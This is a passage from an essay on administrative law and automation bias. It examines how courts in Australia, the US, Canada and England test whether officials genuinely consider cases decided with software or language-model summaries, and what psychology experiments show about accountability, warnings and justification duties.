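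Two lower courts found for McQueen. One thought that reading his answer about his risk of reoffending in his own handwriting might leave a different impression from reading an official's account of it. The High Court agreed that it might, but unanimously held that the minister had made no legal error. Ministers may rely on departmental summaries as long as these are accurate and include all the material facts, a principle that AUSPUBLAW's *Departmental advice in ministerial decision making* describes as longstanding.

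The minister's signed reasons stated that he had considered the documents McQueen submitted. The High Court said that nobody should now accept that statement as accurate, but it still upheld the decision. An untrue statement about what the official read therefore does not necessarily invalidate a decision, even in a country whose courts ask whether the official engaged with the case.

*McQueen* does not quite cover a benefits caseworker who read only a language model's summary of the file, though the benefits office might cite it in the caseworker's defence. The High Court explained that the law treats a department's collective knowledge and experience as the minister's own, and it is not obvious that a model belongs to the department in that sense. The official who summarised McQueen's papers had presumably read them, whereas a model may summarise a file that nobody has read. But the test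 of accuracy and completeness could apply to both kinds of summary, and a claimant who can point to a material fact that the model left out would have a decent case.

### American courts and the official's mind

American law began close to the Australian position. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), businesses at the Kansas City stockyards complained that the Secretary of Agriculture had fixed their maximum prices without hearing or reading the evidence. The Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear". Assistants could sift and analyse the evidence, but the Secretary had to consider it.

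The case then went to trial on whether he had. Secretary Henry Wallace testified that he had dipped into the enormous record, read the businesses' briefs at home and discussed the proposed findings with officials. When the dispute returned to the Supreme Court in 1938, the Court struck down the order because the businesses had not had a fair chance to answer the government's case. But it added that courts should not probe the Secretary's mental processes if he gave the hearing the law required.

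The dispute returned to the court in 1941, after lawyers had questioned Wallace at length about how he studied the record. In *United States v. Morgan*, the court ruled that this questioning should never have been allowed. Justice Felix Frankfurter reasoned that nobody may cross-examine a judge about how a judgment was reached, and that administrators deserve the same respect. Administrators still had to consider the evidence, but the people this duty protected lost the most direct way of finding out whether an administrator had done so.

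The presumption of regularity also makes it harder to prove that an official did not consider a case. Under *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1926), courts presume that officials have done their duty properly unless there is clear evidence otherwise. In 1974 a federal appeals court applied similar reasoning to a new head of the Food and Drug Administration, who had signed complex rules on vitamins less than two weeks after taking office. The court refused to let challengers inquire into whether he had really reviewed the objections.

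There are reasonable grounds for not letting every refused claimant question the caseworker under oath. The office would have little time for anything else, and officials might write down less and discuss cases less frankly. A caseworker's testimony a year later about one file among thousands would also be poor evidence of what they thought at the time.

In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court reached the limit of its deference and rejected an official's stated reason for a decision. Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census, saying that the Justice Department wanted the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. More than 12,000 pages of additional documents showed that he had wanted the question from early in his tenure, and that his staff had looked for another department to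 request it.

The Supreme Court held that the evidence before Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross could have supported his decision to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. But it sent the decision back by five votes to four because his explanation, that the question would help enforce voting rights law, "seems to have been contrived". Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that reviewing judges need not be more naive than ordinary citizens. Officials may have unstated reasons as well as stated ones, but the mismatch between Ross's explanation and the evidence was too great. The court reached this conclusion without Ross's testimony, because it had blocked an order requiring him to testify.

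A rubber-stamping caseworker rarely has a secret plan of this kind. Their real reason is "the score was 7", and the office may openly tell staff to use the score. The case is closer to Ross's if the caseworker signs a model's letter about the €1,800 deposit without reading it, because the letter then gives a reason that played no part in the decision. The claimant would still need documents to show that the stated reason wasn't the real one, and few people whose benefits have stopped can obtain 12,000 pages of them.

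### Chinook and the Canadian reasons

Canadian courts also focus on reasons, but they examine them more closely than they used to. Lang (2021), in *Reviewing Algorithmic Decision Making in Administrative Law*, traces the duty to *Baker* (1999), where the Supreme Court of Canada required written reasons for some important decisions. In a later case about nurses in Newfoundland, the court held that bad reasons did not breach the duty of fairness as long as reasons existed. Under that rule, a one-line letter citing a high score might have been enough. Under *Vavilov*, a court can set a decision aside if the official failed to grapple with the person's central arguments, because that failure may call into question whether the official was "alert and sensitive to the matter before it".

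Visa applicants have tried this approach against Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that Canada's immigration department built to speed up the processing of applications to visit, study or work. It displays details from many applications in rows, so officers do not have to open each one in the main system, and helps them produce standard refusal notes. The department says that Chinook contains no artificial intelligence and that officers make every decision.

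In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an Iranian man who wanted to start an elevator business in Canada argued that the use of Chinook had tainted the refusal of his work permit. Justice Henry Brown of the Federal Court accepted that software, which he described as artificial intelligence, had assembled some of the material. But he held that an officer had made the decision and that the court had to decide whether it was reasonable on the record. To hold otherwise, he wrote, "would elevate process over substance". In most later challenges to Chinook, courts have likewise held that using the tool is not unfair by itself.

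Brown is right that a refusal can be sound whatever software the officer used, and his approach spares judges from ruling on each new tool. But an applicant who says that nobody looked at the application is complaining about process, and an officer's signature on the refusal does not answer that complaint. To assess it, the *Carrascalao* judges would have wanted to know how many applications the officer cleared in that hour.

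Reviewing the reasons still gives applicants some protection. Justice Alan Diner of the same court wrote in *Patel v. Canada* (2020) that heavy caseloads do not excuse visa officers from responding to the facts in front of them. Stock notes are vulnerable to that kind of review because they fit so many applicants. Notes that a language model has tailored to each file would be much less vulnerable, even if the officer had not read the file.

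### A duty to inquire into the software

English courts can examine how an official reached a decision without asking what the official was thinking. In *Tameside*, a 1976 case, a newly elected council dropped a plan to replace its grammar schools with comprehensives. It then had a few months to select pupils for the grammar schools, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The Secretary of State for Education thought the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the old plan. He lost in the House of Lords. Lord Diplock asked whether he had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The Secretary of State knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could select pupils without their help.

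In December 2026 Huq argued that this duty should extend to the software. On this view, when AI materially influences a decision, a reasonable authority must look into the facts of the case and whether the system is suitable and reliable. How much it must find out depends on the statute and on how heavily officials rely on the output. An office that uses the score only to choose which files to open would need to find out less than one that suspends nearly every claim scoring 7.

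Williams helps to show what the office would have to ask, because "accuracy" can hide the mistakes that matter. Suppose the software screens 1,000 claims, of which 160 are fraudulent. It flags 100, and 80 of those are fraudulent. Four measures then describe the same performance:

- Accuracy, the share of all claims that it classified correctly, is 90 per cent.
- Sensitivity, the share of fraudulent claims that it caught, is 50 per cent.
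- Specificity, the share of honest claims that it left alone, is about 98 per cent.
- Precision, the share of flagged claims that were fraudulent, is 80 per cent.

A vendor could truthfully advertise 90 per cent accuracy, but the caseworker deciding whether to suspend a flagged claim needs to know the precision. Here it is 80 per cent, so one flagged claimant in five is honest. Precision may be much lower for some groups. If 25 of the flagged claimants have irregular earnings and 15 of them are honest, precision for that group is only 40 per cent. An office that never asked about such groups would not know that the score is wrong about most of these claimants.

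An English court has already faulted a public body for not asking this sort of question, though under a different duty. In *Bridges* (2020), a case about South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition, the Court of Appeal held that the force had breached its equality duty because it had never tried to satisfy itself that the software was free of racial or sex bias. The court did not accept the manufacturer's refusal to disclose its training data as an excuse.

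The *Tameside* duty is weaker than *Bridges* might suggest, because it is mainly the authority that decides what to find out. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a dispute about where to rebury King Richard III, the High Court held that a challenger must show more than that further inquiries would have been sensible. A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed. A benefits office might well lose if it never asked whether its software worked, but it would have a fair chance of winning if it read the vendor's accuracy figure and inquired no further.

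According to Huq, the legal scholar Paul Craig argues in the 2025 edition of *Administrative Law* that the duty should be more demanding when AI contributes significantly to a decision. Craig doubts whether the usual standard is enough, and suggests that judges could scrutinize decisions more closely where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq replies that the existing standard is flexible enough, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more central information about its reliability becomes, until it would be irrational to decide without that information.

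Huq and Craig would probably agree about an office that made no inquiry. They differ in the case of the vendor's brochure, where someone made an inquiry that was poor but not absurd. Huq's version gives the office wide discretion there, while Craig's would let a judge ask why the office had not requested the software's precision or tested it on people with irregular earnings. Craig's version is better only if judges can tell a good statistical test from a bad one, and many would need expert help to do so.

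Neither version of the duty would require the caseworker to open the letter. An office could satisfy the duty for 10,000 claims a month by testing its software thoroughly once and publishing the results, even if its staff approved each score without reading it.

### What system logs add

The *Carrascalao* judges had to piece together one evening from emails and guess how long the printing took. Case-management software can record such things automatically, to the second. A log for the benefits claim might look like this:

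| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:02:10 | Caseworker opens the claim and sees the score of 7 |
| 10:02:16 | Opens the bank statements |
| 10:02:48 | Closes the bank statements |
| 10:02:51 | Opens the suspension letter that a language model drafted |
| 10:02:55 | Signs it without changes |

The employer's letter does not appear in the log. If the suspension letter includes the sentence "We have read your employer's letter", the claimant has strong evidence that the sentence is untrue. This evidence also fills the gap left by *Carrascalao*, because it concerns a single document and does not depend on the size of the file.

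It is still not conclusive, because the caseworker may have read a paper copy or opened the letter the day before. After *McQueen*, an Australian office could also answer that the first screen showed an accurate summary. In *Po'oi*, the applicant's lawyer asked an official in cross-examination whether the government's document system would record someone viewing or downloading a file. But the minister had worked from printed copies, so the system could not have shown what he read.

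Logs are much better evidence that somebody did not think about a case than that they did. If the letter was open for four minutes, the caseworker may have studied it or left the desk. Edits are ambiguous too, as they are when a referee signs an AI-drafted ruling. The most telling evidence in *Po'oi* was an official's recollection that the minister had put aside a different brief that day until someone could transcribe an attached audio file. He is unlikely to have asked for the transcript unless he was going through the attachments.

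A long run of approved recommendations is stronger evidence of rubber-stamping when the software is often wrong. If 20 per cent of recommendations are wrong and a careful caseworker catches half of those, they should reject one in ten. The chance that this caseworker approves 30 in a row is about 4 per cent, and for 200 in a row it is less than one in a billion. If only 1 per cent are wrong, the same caseworker would approve 200 in a row about 37 per cent of the time. Nobody can interpret the run without knowing the error rate, which Huq wants the office to find out.

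Courts have been reluctant to infer much from such patterns. In another visa case, the Federal Court of Australia dismissed an appeal even though the minister had signed, without changes, the reasons other people drafted for the decisions he made from his appointment until 17 March 2016.

Claimants also have to obtain the log. The Canadian department does not keep officers' Chinook spreadsheets once the notes are in the main system. The EU's AI Act requires organisations to keep logs for six months, but these come from the AI system and may not show what a caseworker opened elsewhere. American agencies could object that a log lets claimants probe officials' mental processes indirectly, although reading a timestamp does not require questioning an official. Much also depends on who bears the burden of proof. Missing records usually count against the applicant in Australia, but they counted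 against Uber because it had to show that its reviewers' involvement was more than a formality.

If staff know that judges or managers read the logs, some will open every document and wait long enough to appear to have read it. That would make the records look better without improving the decisions, though a few staff may read a document while it is open.

### In defence of some rubber stamps

All these tests assume that rubber-stamping is bad. Adam Samaha disputes this in "Rubber Stamps" (2025), whose abstract appears in Notice & Comment's *Ad Law Reading Room*. He finds the practice everywhere in government and thinks the case against it is "surprisingly limited". He says it saves resources and can be a second-best response to overwork or legal constraints.

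A supervisor might have to sign 300 changes of address a day that a reliable clerk has already checked. Reading each one again would take hours and catch almost no errors. Samaha would say that the supervisor keeps the formal authority while the clerk has the actual power, and that this can be sensible because it leaves the supervisor more time for harder cases.

Daniel Walters, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in March 2026, is sympathetic but doubts that rubber stamps compare well with the alternatives. Automatic approval adds a step and hardly improves the decision, and any checking by the approver makes the step more expensive. It would often be simpler to give the clerk the authority, or to have the supervisor do the work. Outsiders also can't tell from a rubber stamp whether anyone thought about the case.

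Samaha answers that the simpler arrangements are not always available. A benefits office in the EU, for example, generally can't hand the decision to software without a statute that allows this, and it may not be able to afford twenty minutes of a caseworker's time per claim. Having a caseworker sign without reading is then a predictable adaptation to the law, but the EU's data protection regulators call it fabricating human involvement. Samaha's argument explains the practice better than it excuses it here, because the claimant has a great deal to lose and the software is less dependable than the clerk.

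Samaha is pessimistic about stopping the practice where it does harm. He writes that the law's demand for thoughtfulness "seems modest and likely unenforceable". Cheap measures such as personal sign-offs and waiting periods have limited effects. In *McQueen*, for example, the minister signed an inaccurate account of what he had considered. Thoughtfulness audits, which would check whether officials had thought about their decisions, are among the most effective measures but also the most expensive.

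He has three doubts about such audits, all quoted by Pasquale: rubber-stamping is hard to define and verify, even random audits cost money, and the people who want audits often lack the power to impose them. A court, for instance, can decide who has authority over benefits, but it can't easily run a programme of inspections inside the benefits office.

Deliberation is hard to verify if an auditor tries to measure thought directly. The auditor could instead use the researchers' test for deliberation by adding a few claims with deliberately wrong scores to a caseworker's queue and counting how many the caseworker catches. The auditor would need to intercept any resulting suspensions before they took effect. The count would not show why a caseworker missed an error, and the test would work poorly if the planted errors were more obvious than the real ones.

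Checking a sample of claims also need not take a prohibitive amount of time. Re-examining 2 per cent of 10,000 claims at twenty minutes each takes about 67 hours a month, compared with more than 3,300 hours for a proper review of every claim. Reviewers could use logs to focus some of that effort on caseworkers who never open the evidence.

The doubt about power is the hardest for courts to answer. A legislature or regulator could require audits, but judges mostly see one decision at a time, long after it was made. Pasquale wants judges to revive the doctrines that require officials to consider cases actively and keep an open mind. Those doctrines are strongest in Australia, but its courts have recently moved the other way. They accepted a decision by a minister who read 28 pages, and declined to ask how long it should take to read 414 pages.

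## What having to justify a decision does to judgment

A court that checks only the written reasons assumes that people think harder about a decision when they know they will have to justify it. Psychologists have tested this assumption since the early 1980s, and in a few experiments they gave people an automated aid that was sometimes wrong.

### Students who followed a faulty aid

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka measured how often people follow such an aid against better evidence. In a simulated flying task, eighty students kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half also had an aid that announced events and recommended which button to press. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map never were.

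On six occasions the aid recommended something the gauges or the map contradicted. On average, students followed it 3.92 times out of six. Almost a quarter of the students followed it every time, and only one never did. Students with the aid also missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same events.

The contrary evidence was on the same screen, so these students could check the aid more easily than a caseworker who must open a letter. But they were also busy with the joystick, and the aid was right 94 per cent of the time. Students with the aid still did better overall, giving about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it.

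In the next experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tested some simple remedies. Skitka told some students that they could check the aid against the gauges and the map, and others that they must. A third group was told that they must check and was also taught about automation bias, including the errors it causes and how to avoid them. On average, this group followed 2.59 of the six wrong directives, compared with 3.31 for students told only that they must check and 3.84 for those told that they could.

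Only the training on automation bias had a statistically reliable effect. An instruction to check, the nearest equivalent of a bare duty to consider, did not clearly help. Putting the word "Verify" beside each directive didn't help either. The result somewhat supports the EU AI Act's provision on awareness of automation bias, although the trained students still followed 43 per cent of the wrong directives and missed as many unannounced events as everyone else.

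Working in pairs made no difference, which is a problem for companies that rely on a second reviewer, as Uber did. But Skitka's co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to solve during the task, and only the pilot pressed the buttons. Two people who judge a case separately, as the AI Act requires for face matches, might do better.

### Making people answer for their performance

In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer automation errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability also helped in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, where 52 students had to identify targets in simulated combat. Students whose aid was right 60 per cent of the time made more mistakes than those whose aid was right 80 per cent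 of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

The results for professionals are less encouraging. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes parallel experiments with students and commercial pilots. In both groups, participants who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But in the fuller 1998 account of the pilot experiment, the accountability the researchers imposed had no significant effect on the pilots' performance. Performance depended on whether pilots felt accountable, and the researchers had not been able to produce that feeling at will.

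One likely explanation is that airline pilots already answer for their mistakes, so an experimenter's questions add little. It's also unclear whether feeling accountable made the pilots check, because a conscientious pilot would probably feel accountable and check anyway, and the researchers found the link only when they went back over the data.

Reminding people of their responsibility seems to have even less effect. In *Check the box!* (2023), participants selected job applicants using a dashboard that showed an AI system's recommendations. They checked the recommendations more thoroughly if they had been told that the system could make errors, but not if they had been told that they were responsible for the decision. Participants who checked more thoroughly also tended to choose better applicants.

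A line on the caseworker's screen that reads "you are responsible for this decision" resembles the reminder that failed. It doesn't specify who will ask about the decision, or when. Most psychologists use "accountability" to mean expecting that somebody may ask for a justification, and a person can be responsible for a decision without expecting that.

A duty to give reasons may not help caseworkers as much as accountability helped students in the laboratory, who were there for an hour and had no manager or backlog. Wilkins notes in an Arizona State University thesis that most research on accountability has looked at people dealing with other people, not with automation.

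### When accountability improves thought

The standard account of when accountability works comes from a 1999 review by the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock. They concluded that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thinking mainly when people learn about it before they form an opinion, do not know what their audience thinks, and expect the audience to judge how they decided as well as the outcome. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy and has a legitimate reason to ask.

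In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. He called the useful kind "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience." For this kind to work, people must also respect the audience and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

It matters when people learn that they must justify a decision, because people defend positions they have already taken. In a 1983 experiment by Tetlock, participants read the evidence in a criminal case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. The evidence they read first influenced them more than the evidence they read later. This effect disappeared if they knew from the start that they would have to justify their verdict, but not if they found out only after reading the evidence.

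A typical duty to give reasons is well timed, because the caseworker knows before opening a file that a suspension needs a written explanation. A right to an explanation on request, such as the one in Article 86 of the AI Act, is weaker in this respect, because the caseworker may reasonably expect that the claimant will never ask. Once a claimant appeals, a caseworker who has to justify the original suspension is in the position Tetlock warns about, defending a decision already made.

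The duty does much worse on the audience's views. The reasons are formally for the claimant and perhaps a judge, but the person most likely to read them regularly is a manager whose guidance recommends suspension at 7 or above. When people know what their audience thinks, the easiest response is to adopt that view, which Tetlock calls the acceptability heuristic. A departure rule makes this easier still, because the caseworker knows which answer needs no defence.

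Accountability can strengthen preferences already held in an office. *Do the Right Thing* found that having to justify themselves sometimes led managers to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, even when it was not the most accurate. In an advertising agency, for instance, research supervisors tend to like numbers, while creative supervisors prefer empathy and personal judgment. Having to justify the same decision could push staff in the two departments further apart.

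It is harder to say how far courts judge the process, because they normally see only the caseworker's own description of it. They do mostly ask whether the caseworker reached the decision in a lawful and sensible way, not whether the claimant turned out to be honest, and that sounds like what Lerner and Tetlock recommend.

Judging the process alone may not be best either. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* found that holding forecasters accountable for both their process and their results produced more accurate forecasts than holding them accountable for process alone. A benefits office could apply this fairly cheaply by telling caseworkers what later happened to the claims they suspended. A caseworker who never learns that the €1,800 was back pay has no reason to treat the next such letter differently.

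So the ordinary legal duty meets the timing condition, partly meets the process condition, and often fails the audience condition. An office could improve this by having an independent reviewer with no stake in the score read a random sample of reasons. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011), on American intelligence agencies, sensibly warns that accountability is "no panacea" and recommends controlled field trials of any new scheme. Legislatures rarely run such trials when they introduce a duty to give reasons.

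### Justifying the process without improving it

Even holding people accountable for how they reach a judgment can leave their judgment unchanged. In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) asked people to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were from the length of their legs, antennae and wings and the number of spots on their backs. In the first experiment, 144 people each judged 250 bugs and learned the correct answer after each one.

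One group also had to explain 20 of these judgments, at unpredictable moments, well enough for another person to reproduce them. The better their explanations worked, the higher their chance of winning a €50 voucher. A comparison group only divided its estimate among the four features, and a control group did neither.

One study tested whether having to explain a judgment changes how people make it. A person can estimate how poisonous a bug is by weighing each of its features or by remembering similar bugs. Weighing features is easier to put into words, so people who must explain themselves might come to prefer it, even in a task where memory works better. A caseworker who has seen thousands of claims may face a similar choice between a rule they can write down and a feeling that this claim resembles an earlier one.

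Explaining did not change how people decided. When those who had explained later judged new bugs, their average error was 6.2 units on a scale of 50, compared with 5.5 for the control group, and the statistical analysis favoured no effect of explaining. A second experiment with 110 people used a task suited to weighing features, where explaining might have helped, but again found no effect on accuracy or strategy.

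But people did become less confident in a judgment when they had to explain it. The doubt did not carry over to their next judgment. Participants could not act on it because they explained each estimate only after entering it.

A caseworker in an office who begins to doubt the suspension while writing the letter can still go back to the file. This may be the most realistic way for written reasons to improve decisions, and it is close to what judges mean when they say a judgment "will not write". This possibility suggests that caseworkers should write the reasons before the system lets them commit to a decision.

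The experiment is still a poor match for legal work. Participants' judgments about the bugs didn't affect anyone's income, and participants received immediate feedback, which probably improved their judgment more than any explanation could. They also had no software recommendation to resist. Hoffmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which accountability for the process improved accuracy on tasks that required weighing information. They also cite work in which accountable people used more information but considered irrelevant information more often. A caseworker who mentions every document in the file may therefore be making the decision worse.

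### Antibiotics and an audience of colleagues

The best field evidence that a duty to justify can change professional decisions comes from American doctors, who often prescribe antibiotics for colds and other infections that the drugs do not treat. Meeker and colleagues (2016) tested three ways to reduce this prescribing over 18 months with 248 clinicians in 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles. They randomly assigned each practice to receive none, one, two or all three.

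The relevant remedy was "accountable justification". When a doctor ordered an antibiotic for one of these infections, the software prompted them for a short written justification, which then appeared in the patient's record. If the doctor left the box empty, the record showed that they had given no justification. A doctor who cancelled the order did not have to write anything.

Another remedy sent doctors a monthly email comparing their rate of inappropriate prescribing with that of the best performers. The last one gave doctors on-screen suggestions of alternatives to antibiotics. The table gives the share of these visits at which doctors prescribed antibiotics.

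| Group | Start | After 18 months | Extra fall compared with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 24.1% | 13.1% | – |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 percentage points |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 percentage points |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 percentage points, not statistically significant |

Accountable justification prevented about seven inappropriate prescriptions per 100 visits, beyond the large fall among the controls. The controls may have improved because every clinician was trained on the guidelines and knew that researchers were watching. That could also explain why an earlier pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, found no significant effect from any of the three interventions on clearly inappropriate prescriptions. The overall rate in the pilot fell from 24.7 to 5.2 per cent, which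 left little room for any one intervention to reduce it further.

The effect of asking for a justification faded after the main trial ended. Over the following year, inappropriate antibiotic prescribing rose from 6.1 to 10.2 per cent in the justification group and fell from 14.2 to 11.8 per cent among the controls. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports that only the doctors who had received emails comparing them with their peers still had a significantly lower rate than the controls.

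Northwestern University's *Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (2017) reports the researchers' explanation that the emails made careful prescribing part of how doctors saw themselves, while the justification depended on a software prompt. This fits the result for pilots, whose own sense of accountability mattered more than the accountability researchers imposed.

The fading matters less for a legal duty, which normally stays in force. One of the researchers, Jeffrey Linder, suggested clinics might keep the remedies permanently. But the fading suggests that most doctors had not formed a lasting habit of thinking differently about antibiotics after 18 months of writing justifications.

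Visibility probably contributed more to the effect than writing did. The comparison emails didn't ask doctors to write anything, yet they had an effect of similar size. The justification was also more public than most, because any colleague who opened the patient's record could see it, or an embarrassing statement if the doctor left it out. By contrast, when US veterans' hospitals required reasons for overriding drug alerts, more than half of the entries gave no real reason.

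The trial can't settle this, because colleagues could see the justifications in every group that wrote them. Some doctors may also have cancelled the antibiotic simply to avoid typing, since that was the quickest way to get rid of the prompt. Beck and colleagues found that even a small extra step made people correct fewer figures.

The trial's designers also knew which choice to discourage, but a benefits office may not. Requiring caseworkers to share their reasons for overruling the score with all their colleagues could discourage overruling just as strongly, which would harm claimants when the score is wrong.

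### Testing the *Loomis* warnings

Wisconsin's Supreme Court attached warnings to COMPAS scores to improve judgment by informing judges of the tool's limits. Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested these warnings on 878 Americans who had served on juries. Participants decided whether to grant bail in 50 past cases for which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years.

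Max Planck Law's *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* found that the warnings changed participants' estimates of the risk and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. The warnings also did not make participants better at identifying the defendants who reoffended.

A warning can change an estimate without changing a decision. A judge who would refuse bail to anyone with a risk above 50 per cent might lower an estimate from 70 to 60 per cent and still refuse. That judge could sincerely write that they had treated the score with caution.

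Engel and Grgić-Hlača found that plainer language made essentially no difference, and neither did telling participants how inaccurate such predictions are. Participants became significantly less likely to follow the advice only when they received strong graphical warnings together with feedback and payment for correct answers. But they then rejected the advice more often in cases where it was closer to the truth.

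The strongest warnings made people rely less on the software but also use it less well, so the override rate is a poor measure of success. A warning that a tool is unreliable gives people a reason to distrust it in general, but to use it well they need to know which of its outputs to distrust. The *Loomis* warnings mostly lack this information. A judge would need something more like "this score is often wrong for people with short criminal records".

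The results from jurors may not apply to judges. A judge who sees the same tool and the same warnings every week might learn when the tool fails, but could also easily stop reading the warnings. The experiment tested only the warnings, not the separate duty to name other factors that support the sentence.

### Reasons people invent without knowing it

A duty to give reasons assumes that people know why they decided as they did. Some of the evidence against this comes from experiments on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that they have not received what they chose. Johansson and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to pick the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but on some trials used a conjuring trick to give them the photograph they had rejected.

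Participants noticed only about a quarter of the swaps. The rest of the time, they explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. Some mentioned features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. Their explanations for swapped and genuine choices were about equally detailed and confident, so a reader could not have told them apart by detail or confidence.

People sometimes justify opinions they did not express. Hall and colleagues (2012) had 160 people complete a questionnaire on moral questions, then secretly reversed the wording of two statements they had answered. About 69 per cent accepted at least one of the reversed statements as their own, and many then argued for the opposite of the view they had marked a few minutes earlier.

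The experiments show that people can give fluent and sincere reasons for a choice they never made, but not that ordinary reasons are usually false. Participants saw the faces for only a few seconds and had no reason to care about them, while a caseworker who spent twenty minutes on a file has much more to remember. Participants also noticed the trick about a quarter of the time, so they must have had some access to what they had chosen.

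In a more direct example from automation, the 1998 account of the pilot experiment reports that pilots who described their decisions often "remembered" warning signs that had not been there but that they would have expected to see. A caseworker who does the same could sincerely cite, in the letter to the claimant, a discrepancy in the bank statements that does not exist.

People can also misjudge how much a score influenced them. In another experiment, researchers showed two groups of online workers the same 40 defendants but lowered each defendant's COMPAS score by up to three points for one group and raised it by up to three for the other. The workers who saw lowered scores rated the risk at 3.88 on average, and those who saw raised scores rated it at 5.96. Some workers said they had used the score to verify their own judgment, which is also how the judge in *Loomis* described using it.

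A caseworker who sees a score of 7 first may read the whole file differently, so that an odd deposit seems more suspicious and the employer's letter seems vaguer. The written reasons can discuss all the evidence and still be a rationalisation, because the same caseworker might have found the letter convincing if the score had been 2. Neither the claimant nor a court can detect this from the text, and the caseworker can't reliably detect it by introspection.

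### Deciding before the output appears

The obvious remedy is to have the caseworker read the file and record a view before the software shows the score. Researchers call this a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they can rely on a system. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared several such designs, including this one, with ordinary AI explanations in an experiment with 199 people. Participants accepted wrong advice less often with the forcing designs, taken as a group, than with the explanations. They liked the most effective designs least, which matters to an office that needs its staff to cooperate.

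Later evidence does not point to a dependable fix. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, most of them published between 2023 and 2025, that measured whether people followed AI advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. Seven found that the researchers' remedies helped, five found that they did harm, and six found no clear effect. All but two of the experiments used participants without relevant expertise.

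Twenty of the 22 experiments had several steps. Typically, people answered, saw the advice and then answered again. This is convenient for measuring the effect of advice, but most offices do not work like that. A caseworker who sees the score first has no earlier answer to hold on to, so these experiments may underestimate how much people defer to advice in practice.

Making a judgment before seeing the algorithm's advice also does not stop people from wrongly switching to it. The pathologists in Rosbach's study recorded their own estimates first and still replaced some with the AI's, which made their estimates worse more often than better. Engel and Grgić-Hlača found that the *Loomis* warnings did not change bail decisions, whether or not participants had first decided without the score.

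Asking caseworkers for a first judgment may also lead them to rely too little on the software. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found that people who have already formed an estimate tend to underweight other people's advice. If the software is considerably better than the caseworker, asking for a first judgment could strengthen deliberation but reduce accuracy. Lerner and Tetlock's work suggests that the office can limit this by treating the first view as provisional and not asking the caseworker to defend it, because people who must justify an earlier position tend to become more committed to it.

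A recorded first view also shows what the caseworker would have done without the score, which is useful even if recording it doesn't improve anyone's thinking. Suppose a caseworker decides to suspend 40 of 100 claims after reading the files, then suspends those 40 and 25 more after seeing the scores. An auditor can read the explanations for the 25 changes and check whether they refer to anything beyond the score. In *Loomis*, by contrast, the court had to accept the judge's own statement that the sentence would have been the same without the score.

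The question people are asked may matter as much as the order. Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, studied how people check factual claims with help from an AI system. In early trial sessions, they asked participants whether a claim was true, with no time limit, and participants often read the evidence and ignored the AI. Because the researchers wanted to study the AI's influence, they changed the question to whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research, and added a five-minute limit.

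In the main experiment, the 208 participants rated the evidence as the most useful source of information. But they used it less when the AI also gave a written explanation, and went back to it when the explanation seemed weak or flawed. So a fluent explanation from the software may reduce the reading that a duty to consider is supposed to ensure, especially if the explanation has no visible faults.

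The early sessions involved only a handful of people, but they suggest a simple change to the forms offices use. Offices could ask caseworkers "Are there reasonable grounds to suspect undeclared income?" instead of "Do you accept the recommendation?", which is in effect what the Home Office asks through its IPIC tool. The first question directs caseworkers to the bank statements rather than the output, and it is also the question the law requires them to answer.

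Hiding the score is harder when the software also chooses the cases. If caseworkers receive only claims that score 7 or more, they know the recommendation before they open the file. The office could mix in some low-scoring claims, which would also reveal frauds that the software missed. But adding one for every four flagged claims would mean 2,500 extra files a month, or more than 800 hours of reading at twenty minutes each. Even then, a caseworker who assumed that every file had been flagged would be right four times out of five.

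## What happened where people had to review algorithmic outputs

Courts, job centres and insurers have made people review algorithmic outputs for years, so there is plenty of evidence from outside the laboratory. Much of it consists of override rates. As the earlier example of the two caseworkers showed, a skilled reviewer and one who overrides at random can have the same rate, and so can whole offices that differ in this way.

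Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and each office overrides 60. Staff in Office A are good at spotting mistakes, while staff in Office B override at random, so about a tenth of their overrides fall on wrong outputs.

| | Office A | Office B | No review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 6% | 6% | 0% |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 50 | 6 | 0 |
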